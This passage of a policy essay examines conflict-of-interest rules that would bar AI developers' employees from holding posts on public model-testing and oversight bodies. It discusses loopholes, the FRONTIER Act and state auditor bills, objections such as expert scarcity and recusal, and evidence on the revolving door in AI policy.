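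This clause covers the seconded engineer and the panel adviser, and the chair if her funder is on the list. It covers the tester with a job offer once she accepts it, because the developer then owes her a job. It leaves out the tester's partner and the assessor, who does not work for a public body. It also leaves out the former employee with shares, unless the company still owes her shares.

#### Ways round it

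The developer could pay a tester's salary through someone else, such as a foundation set up by its founders. The foundation may be independent enough not to "act for" the developer. The clause could borrow the 30% threshold that French criminal law uses for linked companies, and cover any organisation that gets at least 30% of its income from a developer or its owners. But that might also cover a small university laboratory with one large company grant.

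The engineer could sign a contract with the developer's parent company instead. The FRONTIER Act extends some duties to a developer's "affiliates", but its definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition might exclude a parent that owns the developer directly. The clause should name direct owners too.

The definition of "AI developer" can create another loophole. The FRONTIER Act counts a company as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under this definition, a company just below the threshold could lend its staff freely. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, even though developers may learn to build equally capable models with less computing. An oversight body could instead apply its rule to the companies whose models it tests.

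If a testing body hired a consulting firm to do oversight work, a ban on developers' employees would not cover the firm's staff, even if the firm earned millions from a developer. Preventing this would take a rule about firms, like the EU's requirement that organisations certifying high-risk AI systems be independent of the companies they assess.

The clause cannot deal with unwritten understandings. An engineer could resign from a developer on Friday, join the testing body on Monday and expect her old job back in a year, without any written agreement. Only a cooling-off period would make that plan less attractive. The clause also could not stop a minister from informally asking a friend at a developer for advice.

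### Proposals since 2025

No American bill introduced since 2025 appears to contain a clause like this. Lawmakers have concentrated on private organisations that check developers, which many of the bills call independent verification organisations (IVOs). The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' list of American laws and bills as of October 2026, the FRONTIER Act itself, and a New York State Senate bill.

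| Law or bill | Stage | Who must be independent | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Auditors of large frontier developers | Financial independence from frontier companies; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Organisations that seek the state's approval as IVOs | Proof of expertise, independence and documented methods |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Organisations that want an IVO licence | Independence from the AI industry, or the state can revoke the licence |
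| New York bill | Proposed | Firms that verify developers' compliance | Ability to deal with conflicts of interest |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Licensed IVOs and other outside auditors | IVOs must be independent of the AI industry; an auditor and the developer may hold no financial interest in each other |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed. An organisation must show that it is independent to get a licence, and it loses the licence if a material change compromises its independence. Audit reports must list the auditors' own conflicts of interest. But the bill sets no similar test for officials. The Under Secretary would write the rules and grant licences, and expert panels would advise on granting and revoking them. The text does not bar a developer's employee from those panels, so a Google employee could in principle advise on whether the firm that checks Google should keep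 its licence. Federal conflict-of-interest law would limit this if panel members counted as government employees, but officials can waive it. The bill could adopt the EU panel's rule by adding one sentence.

Under the Act, developers would also choose and pay their own IVO. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. They propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a shared fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator, and the body that approves evaluators would not do evaluations.

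Of the published proposals, this is the closest to a French incompatibility rule. It separates the organisation that approves evaluators from those that evaluate, much as France separates the mayor who orders spending from the accountant who pays. However, it concerns institutions and does not specify whether an administrator's employee could also work for a developer.

For private auditors, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts, limits on selling other services to the companies they audit, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the two. Public bodies could adopt the registers and cooling-off periods almost unchanged.

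### Objections

#### Too few experts

A ban might deprive oversight bodies of people they need. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are few qualified evaluators and that many of them are developers' staff or contractors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites research showing that agencies often rely on people hired from industry, which can bias their decisions.

A ban on holding a company role and a public oversight post at the same time excludes only people who will not give up the company role. These include executives, whom governments can still consult without giving them a post, and academics who advise a developer for a few days a year. Losing the academics matters more, because a university may have no other specialist in, say, how models help with cyberattacks.

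French deputies made the same objection for villages that struggled to find a mayor, but gave no figures. For AI, the FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many licensed IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Governments can also enlarge the pool of evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose training grants and skill tests like those for forensic laboratories, with some test cases hidden in routine work.

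Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers' staff often know each other and think alike about the risks of AI, which could create a "monoculture". Resignation would not solve this problem, because a former employee brings the same friends and assumptions to the new job. Hiring some testers from other fields, such as aviation safety or medicine, would help more than any rule about second posts.

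#### Recusal is enough

Recusal works well when conflicts are rare, but a developer's employee at a testing body would face them constantly. Suppose the body runs twelve evaluations a year, three on each of four developers' models. An employee of one developer who avoids only her own company's models can still work on nine evaluations, all of rivals' models. If she has to avoid those too, she has no evaluations left.

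This suggests an answer to Chi Onwurah's question, in her House of Commons letter to the British government, about whether a conflict can be too significant for recusal. It is too significant if recusal would remove most of the person's main duties, or if whoever took over the decisions would still report to them. Neither condition usually applies to a tester who left a developer last year and has sold her shares, so temporary recusal suits her well.

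#### Appointed officials are not elected

The French rule that stops deputies from choosing which post to keep protects voters from candidates who do not intend to serve. Model testers are not elected, so copying this rule would have little purpose. An official who takes a company job could reasonably be allowed to choose which post to keep, and would lose the public one if she did not choose.

A ban is in some ways easier to justify for appointed officials than for elected ones. Barring deputies from serving as mayors restricts whom voters can choose, while barring testers from holding company jobs restricts only ministers and managers. Ministers can refuse to appoint someone with a conflict even without a law, but governments sometimes want a particular person enough to accept the conflict, as the White House did when it gave David Sacks waivers for his investments. A law is most useful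 in those cases, provided that the same officials can't waive it.

#### People change jobs instead

Most people known to have moved between government and AI developers held one job after the other. A ban on holding two posts at once would have affected none of the moves that the Revolving Door Project counted among former Biden officials.

In the United States, proposals on jobs after government service have gone further than proposals on jobs held during it, though they are not specific to AI. The U.S. Senate's *Conflict-free Leaving Employment and Activity Restrictions Path Act* (2026), which a committee sent to the full Senate in January, deals with conflicts of interest after government service. In May, senators proposed a lifetime ban on members of Congress becoming lobbyists (Wilkins, 2026, *Senators introduce ban on lawmakers becoming lobbyists*). But President Donald Trump, who promised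 in 2023 to ban federal officials from taking jobs at companies they regulate, had not done so by February 2026 and had let some existing restrictions lapse (Headley, 2026, *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets "revolving door" restrictions lapse*).

An incompatibility rule therefore needs a look-back rule and a cooling-off period. Those rules also depend on the incompatibility rule, because it would make little sense to bar a tester from joining OpenAI for a year after leaving government if she could work there while still in office. But long cooling-off periods can be unfair to people who did not choose to leave. The Revolving Door Project accepts that cuts to the civil service may have pushed out some senior officials who had planned to stay. If a government dismisses a model tester, it could shorten her cooling-off period or pay her for part of it.

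### How much influence comes through double posts

Research on how AI companies influence policy suggests that a ban on double posts would affect a small part of that influence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 forms of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules or the regulator in its own favour. They looked for these in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection gathered by experts and 75 from Reuters. Two researchers read each article separately and then settled their disagreements.

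They found 249 instances of influence, ten of which were cases of the revolving door. Six of the ten were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, officials held a stake in a company while in office. Even some of these four might fall outside a ban on second jobs, because a stake is not a job and the remedy for it is divestment. The most common kinds of influence were shaping public debate, for example by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and ignoring or stretching existing laws.

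The figures measure what journalists reported, not how much each method changed policy. One official with a second job at a developer could affect policy more than fifty speeches. The counts also depend on which articles were chosen. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the experts' articles but only 5% of those from Reuters. The two readers initially chose the same labels for just 21 of the 100 articles, so the boundaries between categories are loose. The study is better evidence of the variety of methods than of their relative importance.

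Some influence comes from people with no public post. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a 2024 article by academics and others on how governments should use scientific evidence to regulate AI. Five of the article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded companies that future AI rules might affect. No incompatibility rule would have applied to them. Listing each author's company beside their name would have told policymakers about these ties.
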